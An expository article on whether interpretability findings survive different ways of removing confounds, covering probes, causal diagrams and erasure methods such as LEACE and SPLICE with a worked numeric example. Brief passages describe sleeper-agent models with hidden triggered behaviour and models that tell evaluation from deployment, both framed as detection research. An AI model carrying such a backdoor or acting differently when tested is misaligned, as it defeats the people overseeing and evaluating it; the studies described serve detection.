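# Robustness of interpretability findings to choices in confound removal

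## What interpretability findings claim, and what counts as a confound

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a trained model, rather than its outputs. Its findings usually link something inside the model to a familiar concept. Researchers report, for example, that a language model encodes how hard a maths problem is, or that one direction among its internal numbers corresponds to refusing a request. Such findings often have a less interesting alternative explanation. Hard problems tend to be longer than easy ones, so what looks like a representation of difficulty may be a representation of length. Length is then a confound, meaning a variable other than the one in the claim that could produce the same result. Researchers can remove a confound in several reasonable ways, which do not always lead to the same conclusion. A finding is robust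 to this choice if it stays the same when a researcher swaps one reasonable method for another.

### Activations, probes, directions and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At every layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are its activations. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which the layers share one running vector per token, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update at layer ℓ as

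h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here Attn is the layer's set of attention heads, which mostly move information between tokens. MLP is a block that transforms each token's vector separately, and h′_ℓ is the stream after the attention heads have added their output. Because every component adds to the stream, researchers can split it into the contributions of individual components.

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict a property of the text from the activations. It is usually linear, ŷ = w·h + b, with one weight for each number in the activation vector. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the practice to 2015, when Köhn and, separately, Gupta and colleagues trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Early researchers often took a high score as a sign of what the model had learned,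 and sometimes of how it did its task. Two later results weakened this interpretation. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on random labels, which a probe can only memorise, and found that nonlinear probes often did nearly as well on these as on real labels. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data in which every example had the same value of some property, so that the property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from those models' activations.

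A direction is a vector in activation space that researchers take to stand for a concept. The weights of a linear probe are one such vector. A simpler method is to take the average activation over texts that have the concept and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024 to find a refusal direction from prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers. Researchers can then measure how far a new activation points along the direction. In steering, they add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether the output changes.

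Ablation is a different intervention, in which the researcher replaces a component's output with a baseline value, such as zero or the component's average output, and measures how the model's behaviour changes. It is one of the main tools for finding circuits, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that researchers credit with a particular behaviour, such as working out which of two people in a sentence is receiving something.

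### Four kinds of claim

Problem difficulty is a useful running example because researchers have made claims of varying strength about it. The weakest claim is that a probe can read difficulty from a model's activations. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) looked for linearly readable difficulty in five model families. In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yin and colleagues (2025) used DeepMath, a collection of maths problems with difficulty grades, and fitted a linear probe to the activation at the last token of each problem. The probe sorted unseen problems into clear levels. It also gave low scores to GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, as the researchers had expected. But GSM8K also differs from olympiad mathematics in vocabulary and topic, which weakens the low scores as evidence that the probe reads difficulty.

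A claim about geometry also specifies where in activation space the property lies and what shape it takes. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), for example, trained difficulty probes on problems in one language and tested them in another. A shared geometry requires the same direction to work in several languages, but separate probes could succeed in each language by using different directions. A linear probe may not capture the whole geometry, because a concept may occupy several dimensions and the probe returns only the most predictive direction through them. Probes trained on different datasets can then return different directions without any of them being wrong.

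A further claim is that the model uses the property, meaning that its output depends on the property. *How Much is Left?* (2026) reports that a single linear layer can read from a model's activations how many tokens the model has left to write. The paper avoids the word "plan" because a readable estimate does not show that the model uses it. To show that, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the output changes.

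The last kind of claim attributes the computation to particular components. In the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, Lee and colleagues linked heads 10 to 13 to easy problems and heads 7, 8, 16 and 23 to hard ones. When they cut the output of the "easy" heads to a tenth and doubled that of the "hard" heads, the probe's difficulty estimate for grade 3 problems rose from 2.7 to 3.8. They then ran a stricter check using a new probe that had played no part in choosing the heads. In this model, an intervention meant to make hard problems look easy lowered the new probe's estimate by only 0.135 when applied to the chosen heads, compared with 0.370 when applied to random heads. In two other models, intervening on the chosen heads moved the estimate more than intervening on random ones.

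*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) orders interpretability claims by Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The bottom rung is association, the middle one is intervention, and the top one is the counterfactual, which concerns what would have happened in a given case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not support a claim on the next. For example, if some activations in a layer correlate with refusing, a researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, the researcher can conclude that intervening there affects refusal under the conditions of the test, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, because other routes through the model may have the same effect.

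In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 papers and judged that about half can be read more strongly than their evidence supports. The figure depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some authors use by convention, without meaning to claim causation, so it is a better measure of loose wording than of error. Loose wording still matters because a reader cannot tell what would count as a confound until the claim is precise.

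### Why a confound depends on the claim

In *Too long; didn't solve*, Cabrera, Saxton-Knight and D'Arcy (2026) tested five language models on 607 new maths problems, with five attempts per problem. The failure rate on a problem had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the number of words in its statement and 0.32 with the length of its reference solution, which the models never saw. These correlations are modest, but they are enough for a probe that uses only length to predict difficulty better than chance.

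If a probe for difficulty reads length, whether that is a problem depends on what the researcher claims. "This probe predicts difficulty on this dataset" is true regardless of how the probe does it. "The model represents difficulty" is a claim about what the activations contain, and a probe that reads length does not support it. "This probe will predict difficulty on new problems" is an intermediate claim, which holds only while length and difficulty remain correlated. Barez and colleagues give a similar example from grammar, in which a probe for parts of speech may succeed by detecting how common a word is.

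The same survey defends a use of probes in which the confound does little harm. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) studied sleeper agents, models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger switches on. They built a direction from question-and-answer pairs unrelated to the trigger, and it separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99% (100% would be perfect separation, 50% guessing). A safety filter only has to detect triggered inputs reliably, so it can use this direction whether it represents deception or something that accompanies deception in these models. Anyone who wanted to use the filter on another model, or to explain why the first one behaves badly, would need to know which it represents.

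### The causal roles a variable can play

Deciding whether to remove a variable requires a causal diagram as well as the claim. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) shows that adding a variable Z to a regression sometimes removes bias from the estimated effect of X on Y and sometimes creates it, depending on which way the causal arrows run. Correlations among the variables are not enough to tell which will happen, so one has to know or assume the diagram. For a claim that a model encodes some property of a text, X is that property and Y is the activation.

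**Common cause.** A variable that influences both the property and the activation produces an association between them even if the property itself has no effect. This is the classic confound, and the researcher should remove it. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*, give an example from Spanish, where nouns have grammatical gender:

`gender of noun ← intended meaning → other words → activation`

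A writer who wants to report a birth will probably pick a feminine noun for the mother and will also write "gave birth", so a probe can recover the noun's gender from the rest of the sentence. The intended meaning, which influences both choices, can't be measured, but holding the other words fixed is enough to remove the confound. Amini and colleagues did this by generating a copy of each sentence with the opposite gender, changing only the noun and the words that agree with it. Probes that had predicted gender from sentence-level activations with over 90% accuracy reached only around 60% once the data included these copies, which shows that most of their apparent success had come from the surrounding words.

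**Mediator.** Here the variable lies on the route by which the property reaches the activation:

`gender of noun → word endings → activation`

The Spanish for "talented programmer" is *programador talentoso* for a man and *programadora talentosa* for a woman. A researcher who removed everything the endings predict from a model's activations would find no trace of gender, but would not learn whether the model encodes it. The analysis would test only whether gender reaches the activations by some route other than the endings. Cinelli and colleagues add that controlling for a variable that is merely an effect of the mediator, here the endings, partly causes the same problem. This warning applies widely in language models because every property of a text reaches the model through its tokens.

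Length can be a confound or a mediator. If wordy statements make problems harder for a model, length is a common cause of measured difficulty and the activation, so removing it is correct. If deep problems take more words to state, length is a mediator, and removing it changes the question being studied. Cabrera and colleagues leave open whether length itself affects difficulty or stands in for mathematical complexity, and their correlation of 0.28 is consistent with both.

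**Collider.** A collider is a common effect of two variables. Selecting cases by it, or adding it as a control, creates an association that was not there before:

`length → defeats the screening models ← mathematical depth`

Cabrera and colleagues included a problem in their dataset only if two strong models failed to solve it. They do not discuss how this filter affects the relation between length and depth, but it can create a correlation between them. Suppose half of all candidate problems are wordy and half terse, half are deep and half shallow, and the two traits are independent. Suppose also that the screening models fail on a problem exactly when it is wordy, deep, or both. The filter then removes only the terse, shallow problems, so every remaining terse problem is deep, but only half of the wordy ones are. A probe that detects length could therefore predict depth in the filtered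 dataset, even though the two were independent in the original pool. Controlling for model failure in a regression on unscreened data would create the same correlation.

**Consequence of the activation.** Some variables that correlate with a property come after the activation in the causal order:

`difficulty → activation → output length`

Models often write more on some problems than on others, but controlling for output length distorts the relation between difficulty and the activation, because output length is an effect of the activations. Lee and colleagues changed output length by changing attention heads. In one test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, pushing the heads towards "hard" shortened the answers to grade-3 problems from about 809 tokens to 692; in a Llama model, a similar push lengthened answers by 267 tokens on average. Cinelli and colleagues allow one exception: if X (here, difficulty)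 has no effect at all on Y (the activation), the adjusted analysis will still correctly find none. This exception is of little use for a single layer or head, because difficulty can also affect output length through other parts of the model. Output length is then a collider between difficulty and the head under study, and conditioning on it can make an unrelated head look informative.

A suspected confound may be part of the concept being studied. Suppose a researcher builds a direction for joy by subtracting the average activation on neutral text from the average on joyful text, and the direction mainly separates text by valence (how pleasant or unpleasant a feeling is). A causal diagram cannot settle whether valence is a confound or part of what joy means, because an arrow connects two variables that could in principle vary separately, and a joy that was not pleasant would not be joy. The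 answer depends on the contrast that the claim implies. Valence is most of the difference between joy and sadness, so removing it removes the finding that the model distinguishes the two. It is a confound if the claim is that the model distinguishes joy from gratitude or relief, which are pleasant too.

It is sometimes less obvious what belongs to a concept and what is a confound. Gender is part of the meaning of *madre* ("mother") and *padre* ("father"), and Amini and colleagues chose to treat both as forms of one hypothetical word for parenthood. Solution length raises the same issue for difficulty. If "difficult" means "needs a lot of reasoning", then solution length is a rough measure of difficulty, and removing it removes part of what the claim is about.

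### Overlap

Even with the right diagram, a researcher can separate two variables only if the data contain cases where they come apart. This condition is overlap. For a yes-or-no property it requires both answers to occur at every value c of the confound in the data:

0 < P(property = yes | confound = c) < 1

Overlap is also called positivity in causal inference. In *Ace-CEFR* (2025), a dataset for judging how hard conversational English is for learners, average sentence length in characters correlates with difficulty at 0.70, but there is some overlap. For example, "The cat is here." is beginner's English and "His ire is epic." is advanced, though their word and sentence lengths are the same. With enough such pairs, one can test what a probe detects when length doesn't distinguish easy sentences from hard ones.

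For some questions, no amount of data provides overlap. The Spanish word for bridge, *puente*, is always masculine, so nobody can observe what a model does with a feminine *puente*. Amini and colleagues therefore restricted their study of gender to nouns for people and animals. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about sentiment and topic. If the two always change together in the data, the method recovers some mixture of them and cannot separate them.

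In other cases a researcher can create the overlap. Researchers studying evaluation awareness test whether a model's activations differ between evaluation prompts and prompts from ordinary use. Evaluation prompts usually come from benchmarks with rigid templates, and ordinary prompts from casual chats, so a probe meant to detect evaluation may instead detect multiple-choice formatting. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) crosses the two variables in a two-by-two design, adding deployment prompts in benchmark format and evaluation prompts in casual form. The design is sound, but the casual evaluation prompts are opening turns from a dialogue dataset and may not closely resemble a real test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its direction from 16 pairs of prompts that match in style, length and topic and differ only in wording that suggests evaluation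 or deployment. The paper says the direction is unlikely to pick up unrelated features. Matching does rule out length and topic as explanations, but the direction could still respond to any mention of tests or benchmarks, since in some pairs that mention is the difference.

### Estimand

An estimand is the quantity that an analysis is meant to estimate. Joshi and colleagues define it as the quantity that would answer the question of interest if one could compute it exactly. An estimator is the procedure that approximates the estimand from data. Writing down the estimand requires choosing one of several precise versions of a vague claim, as these examples for difficulty show.

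| Claim | A possible estimand |
|---|---|
| A probe can read difficulty | Accuracy of the best linear probe on new problems from the same source |
| A probe can read difficulty beyond length | Gain in accuracy from adding activations to a predictor that already has length |
| Difficulty lies along a direction that languages share | Accuracy in one language of a probe trained in another |
| The model uses difficulty | Average change in output when a researcher shifts activations along the direction by a fixed amount |
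| Certain heads compute difficulty | Average change in a measure of difficulty when a researcher replaces those heads' output with a baseline |

"Difficulty with length removed" could refer to three different estimands: the gain in accuracy over length alone, as in the table; the accuracy of a probe among problems of the same length; or the accuracy of a probe on activations from which the researcher has subtracted whatever length predicts. All three are sensible, but they can give different results on the same data.

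Suppose two researchers start from the same activations and remove length in two different but defensible ways. One still detects difficulty in the activations and the other does not. One of them may have left some length in or removed some difficulty. They may also have drawn different causal diagrams, estimated different quantities under the same name, or had too little overlap and made up for it with different assumptions. The disagreement leaves open what the researchers have found.

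## The methods of removing a confound, and what each assumes

When two removal methods disagree about a real model, no answer key exists to settle the matter. A small artificial example does have one. Suppose every text has a property z and a confound c, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal frequency. One can think of z as hard or easy and of c as long or short. Their correlation r is 0.6, which means that they agree in 80% of texts. The activation for a text has only two numbers:

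h₁ = z + noise
h₂ = 2c + noise

The two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Only h₁ carries the property, so the true direction for z is (1, 0), and the two classes lie 2 apart along it.

A researcher who does not know this and uses the difference of means for z as the direction gets (2, 2.4). The 2.4 comes entirely from the confound, because c averages 0.6 in one class and −0.6 in the other, and h₂ doubles that difference of 1.2. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The cosine between the raw direction and the true one is 0.64, which corresponds to an angle of about 50 degrees.

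### Matching, reweighting and minimal pairs

Some methods change which texts are compared and leave the activations unchanged. In matching, the researcher pairs each text that has the property with one that lacks it but has the same value of c, and discards unpaired texts. The confound then has the same average in both classes and cancels, so the difference of means is (2, 0), with a cosine of 1.

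Reweighting keeps every text and weights it by 1/P(z | c), so rare combinations count more. In the example, a long easy problem counts four times as much as a long hard one. The difference of means is again (2, 0).

Both methods reduce precision. One-to-one matching keeps 40% of the texts at r = 0.6 and 5% at r = 0.95. For reweighting, the standard effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) is 1 − r² times the original number of texts, or 64% at r = 0.6 and just under 10% at r = 0.95. Both methods need overlap, and both assume that the researcher has measured every confound that matters; matching on length, for example, does not control for topic.

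Researchers can create the overlap by writing minimal pairs, two versions of a text that differ only in z, as Amini and colleagues did when they swapped the gender of Spanish nouns. Subtracting one version's activation from the other's gives (2, 0) plus noise, whatever the value of c. This method assumes that the edit changed only z. Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021), in *CausaLM*, illustrate how hard this is with a news commentary on Donald Trump. A version about another politician would also need different adjectives and would probably mention different colleagues and rivals. Deleting the name is not enough either, since they expect that a classifier could still tell who the text is about.

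Feder and colleagues therefore edit the representation instead of the text. They train another copy of the language model on an adversarial task, which penalises it for retaining information about one concept, and on other tasks that make it retain information about control concepts. They estimate the concept's effect as the difference between a classifier's outputs on the original and altered representations. The control concepts have to come from a causal diagram, so this method relies on the diagram, as matching does.

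### The confound as a baseline

Another option is to give the confound to the probe and measure what the activations add. The older practice was to train one probe on the activations and another on a baseline, and subtract the scores. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, point out that this penalises a representation for lacking what the baseline already has. Their method trains both probes with the baseline B included:

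conditional performance = Perf([B; h]) − Perf([B; 0])

Here [B; h] is the baseline and the activation joined into one vector, and 0 is a placeholder the same size as h. In the example, B is c. If the probe is a least-squares regression scored by the share of the variance in z that it explains, c alone scores 0.36, and the two calculations give the following results.

| Input | Score alone | Score minus baseline | Conditional performance |
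|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| h₂ | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0 |
| both | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Conditional probing correctly gives h₂ a score of exactly zero, because h₂ carries no information about z except through c. Plain subtraction undervalues h₁, the only informative number, by almost half.

Subtraction and conditioning can also lead to different conclusions about real models. Plain subtraction had suggested that RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, loses information about parts of speech in its later layers. Hewitt and colleagues instead conditioned on the model's word embeddings, which assign each token a vector regardless of context. They found that only the part-of-speech information already available in the embeddings faded, while the information that depends on context persisted into deeper layers. Conditioning did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

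Conditional probing assumes that the probe can make full use of the baseline. If difficulty rises with the logarithm of length but a linear probe receives the raw word count, adding the activations may improve its predictions just because they encode length better. The result also depends on the choice of baseline. In a study of emotion concepts, *World Properties without World Models* (2026) used averaged static word vectors, which contain no context. These reproduced the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded, and dropping every comment with an emotion word or a synonym lowered performance by only about one point. Conditioning on that baseline measures only what the activations add to word-level information, which is a stricter test than controlling for length.

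### Residualising activations

To residualise, the researcher regresses each number in the activation vector on the confound and keeps the remainder:

h̃ = h − β(c − E[c]), with β = Cov(h, c) / Var(c)

In the example β is (0.6, 2). The confound has no effect on h₁, but it correlates with z, which does, so the regression finds a slope of 0.6 anyway. The second number becomes pure noise. The first becomes

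h̃₁ = z − rc + noise

When z is +1, c averages r, so h̃₁ averages 1 − r². When z is −1, it averages −(1 − r²). The separation left between the classes is therefore

2(1 − r²)

The remaining separation is 1.28 at r = 0.6, 0.195 at r = 0.95, and zero at r = 1. At r = 0.6, the difference of means is (1.28, 0), which has exactly the right direction but has lost more than a third of its length. Detecting the separation at r = 0.95 would take roughly a hundred times as many texts as detecting the original separation of 2, because the noise has not shrunk with it.

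When the property and the confound are perfectly correlated (r = 1), there is no overlap, so a researcher who uses matching finds no pairs and has to stop. But residualising still returns zero, which is easy to mistake for evidence that the model does not encode the property.

The shrinkage arises because the regression attributes to c all the variation that z and c share. A researcher could instead regress on z and c together and subtract only the part due to c. In the example, this regression gives slopes of 0 and 2 for c, and the difference of means is (2, 0), as in matching. Both regressions are reasonable, and a paper that says only "we regressed out length" may have used either.

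For a least-squares probe, the simpler version agrees with conditional probing. The residualised activations explain 0.25 of the variance in z, the same as the gain in the table above. Both methods are linear in the confound, so if activations change with length along a curve, subtracting a straight line leaves some information about length in them. Residualising also requires the value of c for every text, including any new text the probe is used on.

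### Supervised erasure

Concept erasure, with the confound as the concept to erase, does not need c at test time. The researcher uses labelled texts to fit one fixed transformation, then applies it to any activation, labelled or not. Earlier work mostly trained networks adversarially to hide an attribute, but such networks are hard to train, and other classifiers could often still recover the attribute.

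#### Iterative nullspace projection

In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues replaced adversarial training with repeated linear projection. The procedure starts by training a linear classifier to predict c, which yields a weight vector w. Projecting the activations onto the space perpendicular to w then makes this classifier useless:

h′ = h − w(w·h)/(w·w)

A new classifier trained on h′ may still predict c, so the researcher repeats both steps until no classifier predicts c better than guessing the most common label. For a binary confound, each round removes one dimension.

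One round is usually too few because the weights of a good classifier don't have to point along the line between the class means. In the example, a least-squares classifier for c has weights proportional to (0.6, 3.28), whereas the class means for c differ along (0.6, 2). After one projection, the remaining coordinate still has a correlation of 0.18 with c. A second round removes that coordinate, and z with it. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the loss is rarely this severe, but each extra round can remove information unrelated to the confound.

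The main test used word vectors with a male or female bias. After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling the two apart fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. The method therefore assumes that anything that reads the activations afterwards does so linearly.

#### Mean projection

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, project only once, with w set to the difference between the class means for the confound. On the same word vectors, one projection was enough to stop linear classifiers from recovering gender, whereas the iterative method had needed 10 to 15. The iterative method did better on some benchmarks of word similarity and bias. However, following the single projection with several random ones produced the same improvements, which showed that they came from deleting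 dimensions, regardless of which ones.

In the worked example, the class means for c differ by (1.2, 4). Projecting out this difference turns the raw direction for z into (1.17, −0.35), with a cosine of 0.96. The method depends on means, which a few outliers can shift. A multidimensional median solves that problem in theory, but computing it exactly takes too much compute for vectors of this size.

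#### LEACE

The reason a single projection is enough became clear a year later. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that no linear probe can beat a constant predictor at predicting a concept exactly when the average activation is the same in every class of that concept:

E[h | c = i] = E[h] for every class i

A constant predictor gives the same output for every activation. "Beat" means achieve a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function, such as the cross-entropy used to train most probes.

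If all classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe can do better than a constant predictor under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, a probe's average loss within a class is at least the loss at its average output for that class. Because the probe is linear, that average output depends only on the class's mean activation, so it is the same for every class, and a constant predictor that always gives this output does at least as well as the probe. For the converse, suppose a constant predictor is already optimal under cross-entropy. Then changing the probe's weights slightly away from zero cannot reduce the loss, which is true only if each class mean equals the overall mean.

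The class means are equal exactly when the covariance between the activations h and the class labels c is zero. A linear map P therefore erases the concept if and only if P·Cov(h, c) = 0. For a binary confound, Cov(h, c) is a single vector, so removing one direction is always enough. This result undercuts Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions in word vectors, which they based on the number of rounds their method needed.

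Many maps satisfy the condition, and LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) is the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(h) = h − W⁺ P* W (h − E[h])

W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions without correlations. P* is the orthogonal projection onto the directions in which the whitened activations covary with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a single binary confound with s = Cov(h, c) and an invertible covariance matrix Σ = Cov(h), the formula simplifies to

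r(h) = h − s · [sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − E[h])] / [sᵀΣ⁻¹s]

In the example, the difference of means for z becomes (1.21, −0.22), and its cosine with the true direction is 0.98.

Written this way, LEACE closely resembles residualising and mean projection. All three subtract a multiple of the same vector, s = (0.6, 2), from an activation, but they set the multiple differently. Residualising uses the true value of c, which is why Belrose and colleagues call it Oracle LEACE. Mean projection and LEACE estimate c from the activation. Because hard texts are more often long, h₁ contributes to that estimate, and both methods subtract too much. From the raw difference of (2, 2.4), residualising subtracts 1.2 times s, while LEACE subtracts 1.31 times s and mean projection 1.38 times, which is why the last two leave small negative second numbers.

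The theorem guarantees only that a newly trained linear probe will score at chance on the data used to fit the eraser, so getting that score on those data just confirms that the code works.

#### SPLICE

Erasing a confound usually damages whatever correlates with it. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a constraint to prevent this. Their method, SPLICE, finds the map that changes the activations least subject to

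P·Cov(h, c) = 0 and P·Cov(h, z) = Cov(h, z)

The first condition is the one in LEACE, and the second preserves the covariance with the property. This suits a fairness application, in which a company wants to remove gender from CVs and still predict occupation, but it does not suit a claim about directions. In the example, Cov(h, z) is (1, 1.2), and the 1.2 comes only from the confound. SPLICE preserves this covariance, so the difference of means stays at (2, 2.4) even though no linear probe can read c any more. The method assumes that the whole association between the activations and z is worth keeping, which a researcher who suspects confounding doubts.

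| Method | Difference of means for z | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 2.4) | 0.64 |
| Matching or reweighting | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Residualising on c | (1.28, 0) | 1 |
| Mean projection | (1.17, −0.35) | 0.96 |
| LEACE | (1.21, −0.22) | 0.98 |
| SPLICE | (2, 2.4) | 0.64 |

SPLICE aside, the choice of method has little effect on the direction but does change its size. Even at r = 0.95, mean projection and LEACE give cosines of 0.90 and 0.92, while the separation drops below 0.2. In this example, claims about a property's direction are therefore safer than claims about how strongly the model separates it. With real data, a vector that short would be hard to estimate, so its direction would also be unreliable.

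The differences in the table disappear if the researcher retrains the probe. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections remove the same directions, a linear model refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. Mean projection, LEACE and SPLICE all remove s, and in the example each keeps only the quantity 2h₁ − 0.6h₂, but places it along a different line. A study will therefore get the same result from all three if it reports the accuracy of a retrained probe, but generally not if it reports a direction or feeds the erased activations back into the frozen model.

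#### Erasing within each class

The remaining quantity equals 2z − 1.2c plus noise, so it still contains the confound. Its average over all texts is zero for both long and short problems. But among hard problems, it averages 0.8 for long ones and 3.2 for short ones, so a probe trained only on hard problems could distinguish long problems from short ones.

This follows from a conflict between two goals, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*. Suppose that an eraser hides c from linear probes within each class of z. The average erased activation then depends only on z. Call the two averages m₊ and m₋. Among texts with a given value of c, the average is

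E[h′ | c] = m₋ + P(z = +1 | c) · (m₊ − m₋)

When z and c correlate, the probability differs between long and short texts (0.8 and 0.2 in the example). Hiding c in the whole dataset as well as within each class then requires m₊ and m₋ to be equal, and by the LEACE theorem a linear probe can no longer predict z if they are. An eraser that hides a correlated confound in the whole dataset must therefore either destroy the linear signal for the property or leave the confound readable within classes. In embeddings of chest radiographs, for instance, LEACE left chest tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis.

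He and colleagues propose a task-conditional version of LEACE, which removes the difference in means between values of c within each class of z. In the example that difference is (0, 4), so the method leaves h₁ untouched and preserves the full separation of 2. Ravfogel and colleagues had already suggested something similar, training the classifier in each round on texts from a single class. However, c stays predictable over the whole dataset, because z itself predicts it. This is acceptable for a claim that the model encodes difficulty beyond length, but not for a guarantee that nobody can infer length from the activations.

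### Removal without labels for the confound

All the methods described so far require the researcher to name and measure the confound. Unsupervised methods try to find unwanted variation using only the activations, and each relies on a guess about where that variation lies.

#### Neutral-text projection

Sofroniew and colleagues used this method in 2026 to clean up directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated it on an open model. The researcher runs the model on text that lacks the concept, here emotionally neutral dialogues, and computes the principal components of its activations, which are the perpendicular directions u₁, u₂, … along which they vary most. The researcher then takes just enough components to explain 50% of the variance and removes them from each concept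 direction v:

v′ = v − Σᵢ (uᵢ·v) uᵢ

Unlike an eraser, this changes only the direction and leaves the activations as they were.

Removing the top principal components of neutral text assumes that variation in that text is irrelevant to the concept and includes the confound. Suppose that in the worked example z is fixed in the neutral texts while c varies evenly. Then h₁ has variance 1 and h₂ has variance 5. The top component is the h₂ axis, which explains 83% of the variance, and removing it turns the direction (2, 2.4) into (2, 0). This is as good as matching and uses no labels for c. But if all the neutral texts are short, h₁ and h₂ both have variance 1, and the choice of top component is arbitrary. The result also depends on the threshold for explained variance. At 90%, the method would remove both components and leave nothing of the direction.

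#### Cluster-Norm

*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) addresses a problem in finding which statements a model represents as true. The search uses contrast pairs, which are two copies of a prompt that end in opposite answers, and looks for a direction that consistently separates the two copies. An irrelevant word added to both copies may fail to cancel out, because a model can represent combinations such as "this word together with a positive answer", which differ within the pair.

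Their method averages the two activations in each pair and clusters the averages. It then standardises the positive and the negative members separately within each cluster k:

h̃⁺ = (h⁺ − μₖ⁺) / σₖ⁺

Here μₖ⁺ and σₖ⁺ are the mean and standard deviation of the positive members, and the method normalizes the negative members in the same way. Clustering on the pair averages is meant to keep normalization from removing the property z. If a pair contains one text with z = +1 and one with z = −1, z cancels in the average and c does not, so the clusters reflect only c. The method assumes that pair averages contain no information about truth, which Laurito and colleagues say seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

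One test of Cluster-Norm used film reviews, with one random word added to half the prompts and another word to the rest. An unsupervised probe called CCS reached an accuracy of 0.53 with ordinary normalisation and 0.77 with Cluster-Norm. A simpler probe based on the top principal component rose from 0.51 to 0.81, compared with 0.94 for a supervised probe. When the distraction was instead the stated opinion of a fictional expert, CCS improved from 0.56 to 0.77, but the simpler probe only from 0.68 to 0.69. So the apparent benefit of removing a confound can depend on which probe is then used.

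#### How well label-free removal works

The broadest test of label-free removal used document embeddings, single vectors that each summarise a whole text. In *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026), Kiepura, Ash and colleagues compared three label-free methods with a supervised reference, LEACE fitted on the true labels. They used six collections of documents in which the confound was the language or source of a text. The first method removes the top principal component. The second groups the embeddings with k-means and gives LEACE the cluster numbers in place of true labels. The third uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each embedding with a few directions from a large dictionary, and passes 32 of those directions to LEACE.

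They measured how well a new linear probe could still identify the confound in held-out documents, using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. To test whether meaning survived, they checked how often a document's counterpart in another language or source was among its ten nearest neighbours. For one collection, they instead measured how well clusters matched topics. Three of the collections show the range of results for their main embedding model. SwiLTra has Swiss texts in three languages, SCOTUS has US Supreme Court documents from three sources, and CAP has bills, executive orders and news on 21 topics.

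| Method | SwiLTra: AUC | SwiLTra: retrieval | SCOTUS: AUC | SCOTUS: retrieval | CAP: AUC | CAP: topic purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 0.492 | 0.999 | 0.626 | 1.000 | 0.242 |
| Top component removed | 0.906 | 0.897 | 0.882 | 0.721 | 0.892 | 0.318 |
| k-means and LEACE | 0.577 | 0.969 | 0.699 | 0.787 | 0.879 | 0.320 |
| Autoencoder and LEACE | 0.615 | 0.916 | 0.727 | 0.770 | 0.713 | 0.263 |
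| LEACE with true labels | 0.577 | 0.969 | 0.615 | 0.800 | 0.658 | 0.352 |

On SwiLTra, k-means matched the supervised reference because its clusters were effectively the three languages. Every method left some of the confound readable, but every method also improved retrieval or topic purity. Removing more of the confound did not always preserve more meaning. On CAP, the autoencoder method hid the source much better than k-means did but lost most of the gain in topic purity.

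Kiepura and colleagues distinguish two reasons for weak removal. A method may remove too few directions. On SwiLTra, removing a second principal component cut the AUC from 0.906 to 0.634 and raised retrieval to 0.968. A method may also remove the wrong directions. With a different embedding model on SCOTUS, the k-means clusters were almost unrelated to the source, and removing the top component left the AUC unchanged at 0.986. Removing more components helps with the first problem but does not solve the second, and a researcher without labels cannot easily tell which one applies.

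Finding the right directions is not enough to remove a confound, because the result also depends on how they are turned into a transformation. Projecting out the 32 autoencoder directions without LEACE left the language of SwiLTra texts almost perfectly readable, at 0.998 compared with 0.616 when LEACE was used. The ranking of the autoencoder method and LEACE with the true labels also reverses with the kind of probe used to check them. A nonlinear probe could still identify the language with an AUC of 0.923 after LEACE with the true labels, but only 0.838 after the autoencoder method.

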